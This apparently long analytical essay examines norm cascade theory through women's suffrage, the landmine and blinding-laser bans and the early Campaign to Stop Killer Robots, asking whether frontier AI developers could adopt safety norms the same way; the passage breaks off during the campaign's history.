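# The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and the Prospects for a Norm Cascade on Frontier AI Safety

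## What a norm cascade is and how to recognise one

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots is a coalition of non-governmental organisations that has sought a treaty on autonomous weapons systems since 2012. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. Earlier coalitions had won bans on other weapons by persuading a group of governments and relying on their example to persuade others. Some people who worry about frontier AI, the most capable models, hope that the few companies training them will similarly each adopt a standard of safe development, partly because their competitors have.

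Scholars of international relations call such a run of adoptions a norm cascade. Whether the campaign started one, and whether anyone could start one among AI companies, depends on what the term means. Used loosely, it covers any cause that is gaining support, which is too broad to be very useful.

### The vocabulary

The term "norm cascade" comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. His *Social Norms and Social Roles* (1996) describes norms roughly as social attitudes of approval and disapproval about what people ought to do. The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink extended his idea from individuals to states. Their *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) defines a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". These actors can be states, doctors or AI companies. The word "appropriate" distinguishes a norm from a mere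 regularity, because people who break a norm meet with disapproval and feel obliged to explain themselves. Researchers use these explanations to detect norms. When American officials gave reasons for keeping landmines in Korea, Finnemore and Sikkink took the reasons as evidence of a norm against landmines, since without one the officials would have had nothing to justify.

Sunstein wanted to know why social arrangements that look solid sometimes collapse within a few years. He starts from the gap between what people think and what they let others see. People weigh a choice's intrinsic value, but also its effects on their reputation and their opinion of themselves. Norms change those last two effects, and so act like a tax or subsidy on the choice. People may therefore follow a norm for decades without much believing in it, while onlookers mistake their conformity for support. When something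 makes dissent a little easier, some people speak up, which makes it easier for others to join them, and eventually the defenders of the old norm meet with disapproval. Sunstein's examples include the attack on apartheid, the fall of Communism and the election of Ronald Reagan, so a cascade need not run in a progressive direction.

A norm entrepreneur is a person or organisation that tries to persuade others to accept a new norm. Bandwagoning is adopting a norm because others have, whatever one's own view of it. The tipping point is the level of adoption after which bandwagoning makes further adoptions follow quickly, and a norm cascade is the accelerating run of adoptions that results.

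### From first advocates to habit

Finnemore and Sikkink divide a successful norm's life into three stages, which differ in who is involved and why they accept the norm.

Norm entrepreneurs dominate the first stage, norm emergence. One example is Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker whose experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859 led him to help found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to persuade military commanders not to treat captured medical staff as spoils of war. Self-interest explains such people poorly, so Finnemore and Sikkink point to empathy, altruism and commitment to an idea. Campaigners rely on persuasion because they can rarely force a powerful state to do anything. Much of that persuasion consists of choosing words. Opponents of "female circumcision" made little progress until they called the practice mutilation and campaigned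 against it as violence against women.

Entrepreneurs also need an organisation to work from. Some build their own, while others work inside an existing body such as the World Bank, whose other business then shapes the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink think that in most cases an emerging norm must also be written into treaties or the rules of international organisations before it can spread widely, because this settles what counts as a violation, but they don't treat it as a strict requirement.

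The second stage is the cascade. States that have already adopted the norm, international organisations and the original campaigners praise states that conform and censure those that do not, sometimes adding material rewards or sanctions. Finnemore and Sikkink call this socialisation. The followers' motives differ from the founders'. A government may want foreign approval because its own citizens judge it partly by what other countries say about it, or it may want to show that it belongs. Its leaders may want others to think well of them, and to think well of themselves. At the tipping point, enough states have endorsed the norm to change what people expect of any state, or of any liberal or European state, and those that stay out face pressure they did not face before.

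Internalisation is the last stage, in which actors follow the norm as a matter of course and no longer debate it. Norms become internalised largely through professional training, which teaches doctors, soldiers and lawyers what to value as well as what to do, and through habit. By this stage, actors' motives for complying hardly matter. Fully internalised norms are also hard to see because few people question them, as with the norms that women should vote and that armies should spare medical personnel.

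Many norms never reach a tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of temperance, a powerful campaign against alcohol that many suffrage organisers also ran. One explanation, from Sikkink's earlier work with Margaret Keck, is that norms spread best when they demand legal equality or protect vulnerable people from bodily harm, especially where the causal chain between the act and the harm is short. Other scholars stress a norm's clarity, or its similarity to one that people already accept. Richard Price, who studied the taboo on chemical weapons, rejects explanations based on the nature of the issue. He argues that chemical weapons are no more terrible than others that escaped such a prohibition. If Keck and Sikkink are right, though, a machine that picks out and kills a person is a better subject for a campaign than a hazard in the training of AI models, where the causal chain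 is long and people dispute most of its links.

### One-third of states, and which ones

Finnemore and Sikkink concede that nobody had yet explained why norms tip or could predict when one would. They offer two hypotheses, which they call tentative. The first is that a norm rarely tips before about one-third of the states in the system have adopted it.

The second is that it matters which states adopt the norm. Some states are critical, meaning the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. For a ban on a weapon, these are the countries that make or use it; a country that never had the weapon gives up nothing by renouncing it. A state may also be critical for its moral standing. Not every critical state has to join, and the landmine treaty, their other main example of tipping, spread without the United States. The same reasoning applies to companies, and the term critical adopter covers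 both.

Finnemore and Sikkink follow women's suffrage over a longer period than any of their other cases, starting with the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848, an early gathering for women's rights in the United States. By 1930, twenty countries, about a third of those then in existence, had given women the vote. Some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. The pace rose about tenfold, from roughly one adoption every four years to more than two a year. If the count starts in 1890, the early pace is one adoption every two years and the acceleration is about fivefold, which is still large.

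The reasons for adopting seem to have changed along with the pace. Finnemore and Sikkink write that before 1930 no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home, but that afterwards countries did so without such pressure. They rely on *The Changing Logic of Political Citizenship* (Ramirez, Soysal and Shanahan, 1997), which analysed 133 countries between 1890 and 1990 and found that national political factors lost influence over the twentieth century while international links gained it. New Zealand, Australia and Finland adopted women's suffrage ten to twenty years before the United States and Britain, so weaker states were not just copying the strongest ones.

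*Women & the Vote* (Teele, 2020), a more recent count, finds that more than thirty countries had given women the vote on equal terms with men by 1930. Its list is longer than the one behind the earlier figure and includes countries that the Soviet Union had absorbed, so the two shares are not comparable, but the one-third figure now looks less certain. A bigger problem is that an adoption curve can bend upwards for several reasons at once. In 28 per cent of the countries that enfranchised women, a colonial ruler or an occupying power imposed the reform. Those countries push up the curve but are not evidence of peer pressure. In the largest group, 44 per cent, some men had the vote before women did, and there Teele attributes reform to a combination of organised women and politicians who expected to win their votes.

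Another weakness of the one-third hypothesis is that Finnemore and Sikkink support it with only two norms, suffrage and landmines, both of which spread. A norm that stalled after winning over a third of states would count against the hypothesis, and two successes cannot show how often that happens. A third of states is therefore best treated as a rough minimum for a cascade rather than a trigger.

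### Why groups tip

The sociologist Mark Granovetter published a good part of the missing explanation twenty years before Finnemore and Sikkink remarked on its absence. His *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) deals with choices between two options where what each person gains or loses depends on how many others choose each one. His running example is a riot, because a rioter in a large crowd is less likely to be arrested. Each person has a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must join before he will, and an instigator's threshold is zero.

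In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before they join. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 were replaced by someone with threshold 2, nobody would join the instigator, even though the average threshold would have risen only from 49.5 to 49.51.

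The general version is short. Let F(x) be the share of the group whose thresholds are at or below x, and let r(t) be the share that has joined by time t. At the next step the participants are exactly those whose thresholds r(t) has met:

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

The process stops when it reaches a share r for which F(r) = r. The first crowd reaches that point only at 100 per cent, while the second reaches it at 1 per cent, because the only person with a threshold of 1 or less has already joined.

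Granovetter observes that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost identical. His warning against inferring people's preferences from the outcome also applies to international campaigns. Some adopters may join a cascade without believing in the norm, and a campaign may fail even though many wanted the norm, because it lacked one government with the right threshold. A group of half a dozen companies has even fewer members who could fill such a gap.

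The knife-edge result depends on people following their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour can make the outcome less sensitive to such gaps, and so more predictable. In the square, if someone with a threshold of 2 happens to join after seeing only one rioter, the riot continues past the gap. The model is also limited, as Granovetter acknowledges, because it takes preferences as given and describes only how they add up. It therefore explains the bandwagon but not the persuading that norm entrepreneurs do in the first stage.

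Until recently the evidence for tipping points came from models and from observation after the fact, and estimates of the minority needed ranged from 10 to 40 per cent. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) produced experimental evidence under controlled conditions in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round the software randomly paired the members of a group and showed each pair a picture of a face, which both players had to name simultaneously. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Although players saw only their own partner's choice and did not know how large the group was, every group quickly settled on a single name.

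The experimenters then sent in confederates, who pushed for a different name and never gave way. Each of the five trials had one group in which this committed minority made up less than 25 per cent and one in which it made up 25 per cent or more. All five smaller minorities failed, including the largest, at 21 per cent. By the final round, an average of only 6 per cent of the other players in those groups were using the new name. All five larger minorities won over a majority. Those of 25 to 27 per cent converted between 72 and 100 per cent of the other players, and one of 31 per cent converted everyone. In one trial, the successful minority had just one more confederate than the one that failed.

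This is good evidence that tipping points exist, but weak evidence about where they lie in politics. Centola and colleagues warn that the 25 per cent figure is not universal. In their simulations it rises when people have longer memories, though it stays well below half. The players had no reason to care which name won, whereas a government that has paid for a weapon cares a good deal whether it remains legal. The groups and simulated populations also had at least twenty members each, and there are fewer than twenty frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability.

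### Four tests

Sunstein's lecture features an invented Californian named John Jones, who considers himself an environmentalist, favours mandatory recycling and does not recycle. States and companies can behave in the same way. A government may vote for a resolution, or a company sign a pledge, and carry on as before. Any test for a cascade has to catch this, and it also has to tell a cascade apart from slow growth and from many actors reaching the same decision separately. Four signs together do the job:

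1. A critical mass has adopted the norm, and it includes critical adopters. For states the working figure is about a third.
2. Adoption accelerates: more actors join per year after the tipping point than before it.
3. Later adopters respond to their peers. They join because others have joined, with little pressure at home and no new reason of their own.
4. Adopters change their conduct. They stop doing something that they did or planned to do, or they start doing something that they would otherwise have left undone.

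The first three come from Finnemore and Sikkink. The fourth is added here to separate adoption from declaration. Finnemore and Sikkink are right to measure a norm's strength separately from behaviour, because they want to find out whether norms affect behaviour, and a definition that included behaviour would settle that question in advance. But anyone asking whether a campaign made weapons or AI models safer also needs to know about behaviour.

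Women's suffrage largely meets these tests. Enough countries adopted it, and adoption accelerated. Peer influence played a part, though not in countries where an outside power imposed the reform. A law that lets women vote is itself a change in state conduct, although Teele notes that the United States, Canada and South Africa kept racial exclusions until the 1960s or later. She also reports that since 1950 every new constitution that gives men the vote has given it to women on the same terms, which is a very clear sign that states have internalised the norm.

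Two papers bear on how strictly to apply the fourth test. *Social Norms and Social Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Shadmehr, 2023) models people who have their own convictions but also wish to conform, and finds that overall behaviour changes more slowly than beliefs about proper behaviour. So a norm that has not changed behaviour a year after its adoption may still do so. *Why norms rarely die* (Percy and Sandholtz, 2022) rejects compliance as a measure of a norm's strength, because norms can survive a great deal of violation. That is probably right, but the fourth test measures whether the cascade has changed conduct. An actor that adopts a norm and then breaks it therefore fails the test, whether or not the norm survives.

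### Objections to the life cycle

Later scholars have found the three-stage scheme too simple. In *Norms and Norm Contestation*, Orchard and Wiener (2023) survey several criticisms. The scheme gives norm entrepreneurs a role only at the beginning and overlooks the possibility that a state or its president may be the entrepreneur. It also neglects domestic politics as the norm spreads and pays too little attention to opponents. The opponents in their survey include saboteurs, who undermine norms already in place, and "antipreneurs", who defend the status quo against a new norm, as Russia has done with the doctrine that states have a responsibility to protect populations from atrocities.

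Some of these criticisms are unfair to Finnemore and Sikkink, who write that completion of the cycle is not inevitable and that many norms never reach a tipping point. They also insist that a new norm always emerges among existing ones. In their account, norm entrepreneurs stay active after the first stage. The Red Cross, for example, kept teaching the rules to soldiers and publicising violations after governments had signed the Geneva Convention. A defender can fairly say that the stages describe success and do not promise it. The complaint about organised opposition is harder to answer, because Finnemore and Sikkink write a lot about resistance from old habits and beliefs but much less about resistance from people who aim to stop the norm.

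As a 2012 post at Duck of Minerva, a blog on international relations, points out, the norm life cycle stops at internalisation, and a later scholar, Ryder McKeown, extended it to decline. *How Norms Die* (2014), an article about torture and assassination in American security policy, finds that most of this literature presumes change runs towards stricter control of behaviour. Percy and Sandholtz argue that claims of norm death are usually mistaken. They re-examine four norms said to have died, including those against torture and mercenaries, and conclude that people had modified or replaced them, or that they had become obsolete. Finnemore and Sikkink left some room for this, since they expected established norms to become the standard that newer ones compete with. Panke and Petersohn are more willing to say that norms die, and they specify when. If the challengers are stronger than the defenders,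 they expect a precise norm to die in a changing environment, because nobody can reinterpret it to fit, and a vague norm to survive in a stable one. This conflicts with the advice that clear and specific norms spread best. Anyone drafting rules for a technology that changes every few months has to choose between a rule that others can easily adopt and one that will still apply in two years.

The strongest objection is that a norm's meaning can change as it spreads. Finnemore and Sikkink treat a norm as much the same thing at the end of a cascade as at the beginning, which Orchard and Wiener call a "stability assumption". But governments adapt international norms to local beliefs as they adopt them, and sometimes discover only later that they had agreed to different things. In 2008 the French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, invoked the responsibility to protect as grounds for sending aid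 into Myanmar after a cyclone without its government's consent, and the UN's adviser on the doctrine called that a misapplication. Krook and True traced two norms of gender equality, one about balance between men and women in decision-making and the other about attention to gender across all policy. They found that the two converged briefly in the mid-1990s and then developed separately, often in tension with each other.

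Defenders of the life cycle have no full reply to this, and it directly affects the first of the four tests. Counting adopters is useful only if they have adopted the same standard. Fifty governments may favour "human control" over weapons but disagree about what it requires. Opponents can exploit the confusion by promoting a rival norm, which is a weaker or different standard from the one campaigners want. In a simple tally, a government or company that adopts the rival norm can look like another convert.

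## The bans on landmines and blinding lasers

The 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel landmines became the standard example of a norm cascade. Governments had banned blinding lasers two years earlier, with much less public attention and before any army had used them in battle. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have treated such bans as precedents, but the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer think they have done so too readily. The two bans came about so differently that it is doubtful whether the laser ban involved a cascade.

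### A treaty negotiated outside the UN

An antipersonnel mine explodes when someone steps on it or comes too close, possibly decades after the war has ended. In 1992 six non-governmental organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines to seek a complete prohibition. The obvious forum was the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which already had some rules on mines. But the CCW works by consensus, so any one party can block a decision, and some parties relied heavily on mines. A review of the rules ended in May 1996 with only modest new limits. For instance, armies had to make their antipersonnel mines detectable, but they could keep laying them.

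By then Canada had decided to try another route. In October 1996 its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted 50 states and 24 observers at a strategy conference in Ottawa. At the close he invited governments to return in fourteen months to sign a treaty that nobody had yet negotiated. *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), a history on the blog Global Rift, draws on Canada's Library of Parliament to describe how Canada worked with campaigners, assembled a coalition of small and middle powers that already agreed with one another, and deliberately avoided the UN's disarmament bodies.

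Two procedural choices made the timetable possible. Delegates at the final negotiations, held in Oslo in September 1997, could settle disputes by a two-thirds vote, and only states that had already declared their support for a ban had a full vote. The United States wanted an exception for Korea, among other changes. It could have blocked agreement in the CCW until it got one, but in Oslo it had to persuade governments that had promised a ban without exceptions. It failed and stayed out of the treaty.

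On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty. Members agree never to use, develop, produce, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their mined land, and they may not attach reservations. The treaty entered into force in March 1999, faster than any multilateral arms treaty before it. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines and its coordinator, Jody Williams, had won the Nobel Peace Prize two months before the signing.

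### Counting the supporters

In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty. Finnemore and Sikkink write that 124 "ratified" it. A signature announces an intention, while ratification, which often needs a vote in parliament, makes the treaty binding. Canada did both on the first day, but most signatories took longer to ratify. The error matters a little here because a signature is a declaration, and the fourth test is meant to look behind declarations.

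The best count by date comes from the political scientist Margarita Petrova's *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development* (2019), which draws on the campaign's own lists and the conference records. The last column is calculated from her figures.

| Date | States in support | Basis of the count | New states per month since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1994 | 4 | Statements or national policies for a ban | – |
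| October 1995 | 21 | Same | 1.2 |
| April 1996 | 34 | Same | 2.2 |
| October 1996 | 50 | Attendance at the Ottawa conference, without observers | 2.7 |
| June 1997 | 97 | Endorsement of a declaration at a conference in Brussels | 5.9 |
| December 1997 | 122 | Signature of the treaty | 4.2 |

Only eight more states signed in the twelve months after the ceremony, since most of the willing had already done so.

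On these figures, the landmine ban comfortably passes the second test, acceleration. Some of that acceleration may be an artefact, because the basis of the count changes three times. Finnemore and Sikkink put the number of supporters at 60 in May 1997, about a third of all states. If that figure and Petrova's are both right, 37 more governments became supporters in roughly a month. Voting rights probably explain this increase better than persuasion by campaigners does. Endorsing the Brussels declaration showed the support a government needed for a full vote in Oslo, so even a hesitant government had a reason to endorse it by the end of June.

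Petrova thinks the cascade began earlier than the one-third hypothesis implies. On 22 April 1996, when Canada first made its plans known, 29 states had called for an immediate ban, which she calculates as 15 per cent of all states. Her figures leave room for doubt, because states joined only slightly faster over the next six months, and in October 1996 only about a quarter of all states supported one. The sharp rise came between then and June 1997, the period in which supporters passed a third of all states.

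On the first test, the 122 states were well over half the world's total and included some critical adopters. Britain and France, which both produced mines, publicly backed the treaty in mid-1997. A cascade can happen without every critical state, but the United States, Russia and China, three of the largest military powers, never joined.

### An engineered cascade

Petrova argues that the treaty succeeded partly because of those three. In her account, norms can gain support because great powers oppose them, and campaigners working with a few leading governments can engineer a cascade that starts earlier than the usual theory predicts. The early joiners wanted to be seen as leaders, and campaigners rewarded them with public praise, which she calls "naming and praising". They were not copying their peers or being shamed into joining.

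Opposition could help the campaign for a landmine ban. The deadlock in the CCW gave Canada a respectable reason to negotiate outside it. With the great powers absent or hostile, countries that rarely get the chance to lead could do so, and a foreign minister in Ottawa or Oslo could win credit that would otherwise have gone to Washington. A treaty written without the main objectors could also be stricter, because it didn't need exceptions to win their consent.

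The strongest support for her view is that much the same thing happened again with cluster munitions. These weapons scatter small bombs over a wide area, and many fail to explode until someone disturbs them. Petrova counts eight states that favoured a new agreement on them in September 2006. The number rose to 30 during ten days at a CCW conference that November, and Norway announced its own process just afterwards. Forty-six states backed the process in February 2007, 65 that May and 82 the following February, and 94 signed the treaty in December 2008. Both processes began with about 30 supportive states and ended with about a hundred or more signatures within two years or so. Many of the same governments and organisations took part in both and seem to have learned a method, though the similarity could be a coincidence.

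Two successes cannot show how reliable the method is. We would learn more from a process that a middle power launched with 30 supporters and that then failed. Many of the governments that signed also earned praise easily, because they had few mines or cluster munitions, or little expectation of using them.

Petrova's account complicates the third test, which asks whether later adopters joined because others had. A government that joins early to win praise cares what others think, but it isn't following other adopters. If she is right, peer influence should be clearest among the states that joined in the second half of 1997, when staying out had become conspicuous. Finnemore and Sikkink report that South Africa's decision to support the treaty under Nelson Mandela was very influential, especially elsewhere in Africa. The British and French decisions to support the ban are weaker evidence.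 Finnemore and Sikkink say only that these "could well have contributed" to what followed, and a change of government could explain each decision, since Labour had won in Britain in May and the Socialists in France in June. The landmine ban probably passes the third test, but nobody has shown this as carefully as Ramirez and his colleagues did for women's suffrage.

### What armies did afterwards

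Members of the treaty went well beyond signing a pledge. They destroyed mines they had paid for and spent more money clearing others. Landmine Monitor, the campaign's annual research report, counts 94 countries that have finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in total, according to Global Rift. Thirty-two members have cleared every minefield they knew of, most recently Croatia in March 2026. The number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 by 2024.

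The conduct of states outside the treaty is harder to explain, because they had promised nothing. In *Entrapping Gulliver*, Bower follows American policy over twenty-five years and finds that it moved towards the ban even though the United States never joined. He attributes this to "rhetorical entrapment", in which campaigners exploit the tension between what a government says and what it does. American officials tried to deflect criticism by conceding that mines do serious humanitarian harm. They then had to explain why the army still needed mines, and each explanation gave campaigners and their allies in American politics something new to dispute. Successive administrations adopted more and more of the campaign's language, and the search for alternative technologies followed. A norm can therefore change the behaviour of a critical state that refuses to accept it.

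But some of the restraint is older than the treaty. The United States stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992, the year the campaign began and five years before the treaty was signed. The treaty may help explain why this moratorium lasted so long, but not why it began. The moratorium ended in 2024, when the United States sent mines to Ukraine, which Landmine Monitor (2025) says undermined the global stigma against the weapon. The same report finds that India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea, all outside the treaty, appear to be still actively producing mines, and that Russia and Myanmar use them widely. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) counts at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020, and links the toll partly to new use, production and acquisition.

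The landmine ban therefore clearly passes the fourth test for its members and partly passes it for non-members. Non-members showed the most restraint when they had least to lose by it, and have been much less careful when at war or when arming a friendly state at war.

### Five members leave

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced that they "unanimously recommend withdrawing from the Ottawa Convention" (Counter-IED Report, *Poland and Baltic states want to exit landmine treaty*). They cited the military threat from Russia, which is not a party to the treaty and has laid mines across much of Ukraine. Stohl's *Undermining a Landmark Landmine Convention* summarises their rationale as wanting every available tool to deter and counter Russian aggression. Stohl wrote on 24 March about these four countries, and Finland soon joined them.

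The three Baltic states gave formal notice that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty on 27 June 2025, followed by Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025). Withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, so the Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

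Ukraine could not do the same, because the treaty does not let a state leave during an armed conflict. It has instead declared the treaty suspended while the war lasts, which Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) calls unlawful. The United Nations has reported that the Monitor found indications, though not proof, of new mine use by Ukraine in 2024 and 2025.

The sequence of exits gives only limited support to the idea of a reverse cascade, in which each exit makes the next one easier. Four of the five governments moved together, by agreement, in response to the same threat. Acting together may well have made it less embarrassing to leave a humanitarian treaty, but none of them was following a trend. Finland is the best candidate for a follower, but it has the longest border with Russia of any European Union country and had reason to reconsider mines without Latvia's example. No further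 exits had followed by the start of December 2026, more than fifteen months after Poland gave notice, when Global Rift still counted five departures and 162 remaining members. The Marshall Islands and Tonga had joined in 2025, though neither had much military need for mines.

Other members responded mildly. Human Rights Watch's list of those who reacted publicly includes at least 22 of them, the Red Cross and the UN secretary-general, and 101 Nobel laureates signed an appeal. When the treaty's members met in Geneva in December 2025, they expressed "regret", according to a news report that TRANSCEND (2025) republished. Finnemore and Sikkink's theory relies on states censuring those that abandon a norm. Few governments wanted to punish the states that did so here, which were allies of many potential critics and had a frightening neighbour.

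The five governments that left had evidently not internalised the ban, or not deeply enough for it to survive Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. According to *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026), Lithuania ratified the treaty in 2003, Estonia and Latvia acceded in 2004 and 2005, and Finland and Poland ratified in 2012. All five joined only after the treaty was well established. The Baltic states did so at about the time they entered the European Union and NATO, when looking like a normal European country was especially useful. Their timing closely fits the bandwagon motive, which gives a government little reason to stay once its security seems to be at stake.

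A border with Russia could explain both the late joining and the early leaving, though Norway's record makes this less convincing as a full explanation. Norway also borders Russia, but it hosted the negotiations in Oslo, joined early and has stayed. One country is weak evidence, and Norway's border is short and remote, but its record fits the idea that governments that helped make a norm hold on to it more firmly than those that accepted it later.

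The withdrawals also show how hard it is to tell whether a government has internalised a norm. Most of the treaty's members do not expect an enemy army to cross a particular stretch of ground, so they have had little reason to consider laying mines. Even after decades of compliance, it is unclear which of them would still refuse to lay mines if they were seriously tempted to.

The norm still has some force, since the five governments gave reasons for leaving, filed their notices and waited six months. This fits the pattern Percy and Sandholtz describe. But the exits also fit Panke and Petersohn's warning about precise norms. The ban allows no exceptions or reservations, so a government that wanted defensive minefields along one border could not reinterpret the treaty to permit them and had to leave. Ukraine, which could not leave, tried to reinterpret the treaty, and the UN and lawyers objected.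 The ban's clarity made it easy to campaign for in 1997 but left members no middle course in 2025. The demining charity MAG has asked the states that left to observe the norm from outside the treaty, as the United States did for years. Global Rift reports that NATO's eastern members are instead planning to lay mines again.

### Blinding lasers

In the 1980s, when armies were already using lasers to measure distances and guide weapons, military researchers began to consider using them to blind enemy soldiers. To prevent this, Sweden and Switzerland submitted a draft resolution to an international Red Cross conference in 1986, arguing that such weapons would break the existing rule against causing unnecessary suffering. They also raised the matter at the UN General Assembly.

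At first they made little progress. Most governments did not know about the research and thought blinding lasers were science fiction. The International Committee of the Red Cross responded with a series of expert meetings on the technology and on what blindness does to people. Its specialists argued that a blinded soldier usually has no prospect of treatment and suffers severe psychological harm. A particularly effective argument was that many countries still executed criminals, but none still blinded them as a punishment. In 1994 the Red Cross published a pamphlet that compared lasers to the gas attacks of the First World War, which had also blinded soldiers. This allowed campaigners to point to real victims of blinding, although laser weapons had none yet.

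Non-governmental organisations, including Human Rights Watch and groups that worked with blind people, did some lobbying, but there was no mass campaign like the one against landmines. Two events in 1995 mattered more. Early in the year, manufacturers offered for sale two laser weapons capable of blinding people, after which governments found it harder to dismiss the danger as remote. Then the United States, which had resisted a ban and had its own research programme, changed sides. Shortly before the next CCW conference, after pressure from Human Rights Watch and others, the Department of Defense cancelled the programme, and the defence secretary, William Perry, announced that he had prohibited lasers intended to blind. The United States, the country best placed to build the weapon, then helped to push the ban through, and in October 1995 the parties to the CCW agreed by consensus on a protocol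 banning it.

States reached consensus by keeping the rule narrow. The protocol covers lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. As the Pentagon had insisted, it does not cover the many other military lasers, even when they blind someone by accident. Landmine campaigners, who were at the same CCW conference, would have rejected an equivalent compromise. Armies gave up little under the laser rule, because few had built the prohibited weapons into their plans and none had to destroy a large stockpile.

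The laser ban does very well on the first of the four tests. More than 100 states have joined the protocol, including the United States, Russia and China, none of which has joined the landmine treaty. It does poorly on the second, which is whether support built slowly and then sped up. Two governments and the Red Cross spent nine years trying to persuade mostly indifferent governments, and then the parties agreed all at once. There is also little sign of the third, bandwagoning. The most important government to change its position did so under domestic pressure, and because the parties agreed by consensus, it is hard to tell who followed whom.

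The fourth test is difficult to apply to any preventive ban, because success means that something does not happen. The cancelled American programme is firm evidence of changed conduct. It is less clear why no army has made blinding soldiers a regular method of war, since many had concluded that the weapon was of limited use, and some might have dropped it anyway. The protocol probably helped, because even a weapon of limited use can spread if it is cheap and nobody objects to it.

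The world got a durable prohibition on blinding lasers without much of a norm cascade. When the few actors able to produce a weapon do not badly want it and can be brought together to negotiate, persuading them directly may work better than pressuring them by winning over many others.

### Acting before the weapon exists

Governments have rarely tried to regulate a weapon before its widespread use, and the other attempts had less clear-cut results. In 1868 Russia convened a conference to renounce bullets that exploded inside the body, and 19 states signed the resulting declaration in St Petersburg. Russia may have hoped to stop its rivals from adopting the bullets. Britain, which relied on technology to make up for a small army, secured a clause limiting the ban to wars between signatories. Because all the signatories were European, Britain could still use the bullets in its colonies.

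Efforts to restrict bombing from the air were less successful. The Hague conference of 1899 prohibited it for five years, at a time when it meant dropping explosives from balloons and nobody could aim them. By the next conference, in 1907, France, Germany and Italy had made progress with aircraft and opposed renewing the ban. Britain had refused to ratify the first ban but wanted to extend it because it feared that aircraft would threaten its naval supremacy. The first successful bombing from an aeroplane followed in 1911. Jurists drafted rules in 1923 that no government adopted, and a proposal in the 1930s to abolish bombers altogether failed. States did not agree on detailed rules about which targets on land they could attack from the air until 1977.

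In all these cases, campaigners had to overcome a lack of evidence of harm. When delegates in 1899 discussed shells filled with poison gas, the American naval officer Alfred Thayer Mahan objected that nobody could yet prove them inhumane, since nobody had developed them. Landmine campaigners, by contrast, could introduce delegates to people who had lost legs. But waiting for such evidence makes a weapon harder to give up, because by then armies have stocks, training and factories to defend.

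A state that expects to lead in a new weapon usually resists limits on it, but a state that expects the weapon to leave it worse off may support limits for selfish reasons, as Britain did with aircraft. These expectations can change fast. Only eight years passed between the balloon ban and the refusal to renew it. Blinding lasers were an unusually good case for early action because governments expected little military benefit from them and could easily see why blinding people on purpose was repugnant.

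One defence of early regulation is that even a failed rule gives later lawmakers something to build on. The St Petersburg declaration against explosive bullets is good evidence for this, because an imperfect rule spread to a similar weapon. When Britain began making the expanding "dum-dum" bullet in the 1890s, critics immediately said that it violated the spirit of the declaration. Other states banned it at The Hague in 1899, and by 1907 Britain had given way, worried about its reputation, although some of its officers still wanted the bullet.

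The argument is much weaker for bombing. The prewar rules did influence how people talked about it. French commanders felt obliged to justify their first large raid on German factories in 1915 by saying that the factories made poison gas, and the League of Nations cited the unadopted rules of 1923 when it condemned the bombing of cities in Spain and China. A norm existed, if the test is whether people felt they had to justify their actions. But seventy years passed between the failure of 1907 and the agreement of 1977, and in that time air forces destroyed many cities. If a rule can fail for that long and still count as a foundation, it is hard to see what failure would count against the argument.

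## How the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots put the issue before governments

In 2007 very few diplomats had thought about autonomous weapons. In 2013 the parties to the CCW agreed to discuss them. Academics gave most of the early warnings, but governments began to respond only after experienced disarmament organisations took up the subject in 2012.

### From a newspaper article to the United Nations

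Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield with no background in campaigning, warned in the *Guardian* in 2007 about robots that would decide on their own to kill. In 2009 he and three other academics, Jürgen Altmann, Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow, founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which called for a ban on such robots. In 2010 Philip Alston, the UN's independent expert on extrajudicial executions, said that the legal and moral questions about military robots needed urgent attention. The first government action listed in Stop Killer Robots' own timeline, *The story so far*, dates from November 2012.

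By then disarmament organisations had begun to act. In March 2012 Article 36, a small British group, publicly called for a ban. The coalition dates its founding to October, and Stop Killer Robots' *Campaigner's Kit* names Human Rights Watch and ICRAC among the seven founding organisations. *Targeting Lethal Weapons* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, 2019), which draws on interviews with several participants, dates the founding meeting to 17 November and leaves ICRAC off the list. In its account, Human Rights Watch and its partners invited Sharkey after that meeting. It is therefore unclear whether the academics helped to design the coalition or joined after others had designed it.

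On 19 November Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a report calling for a pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons. The US Department of Defense issued a directive on these weapons the same month, making the United States the first country with a published policy on them.

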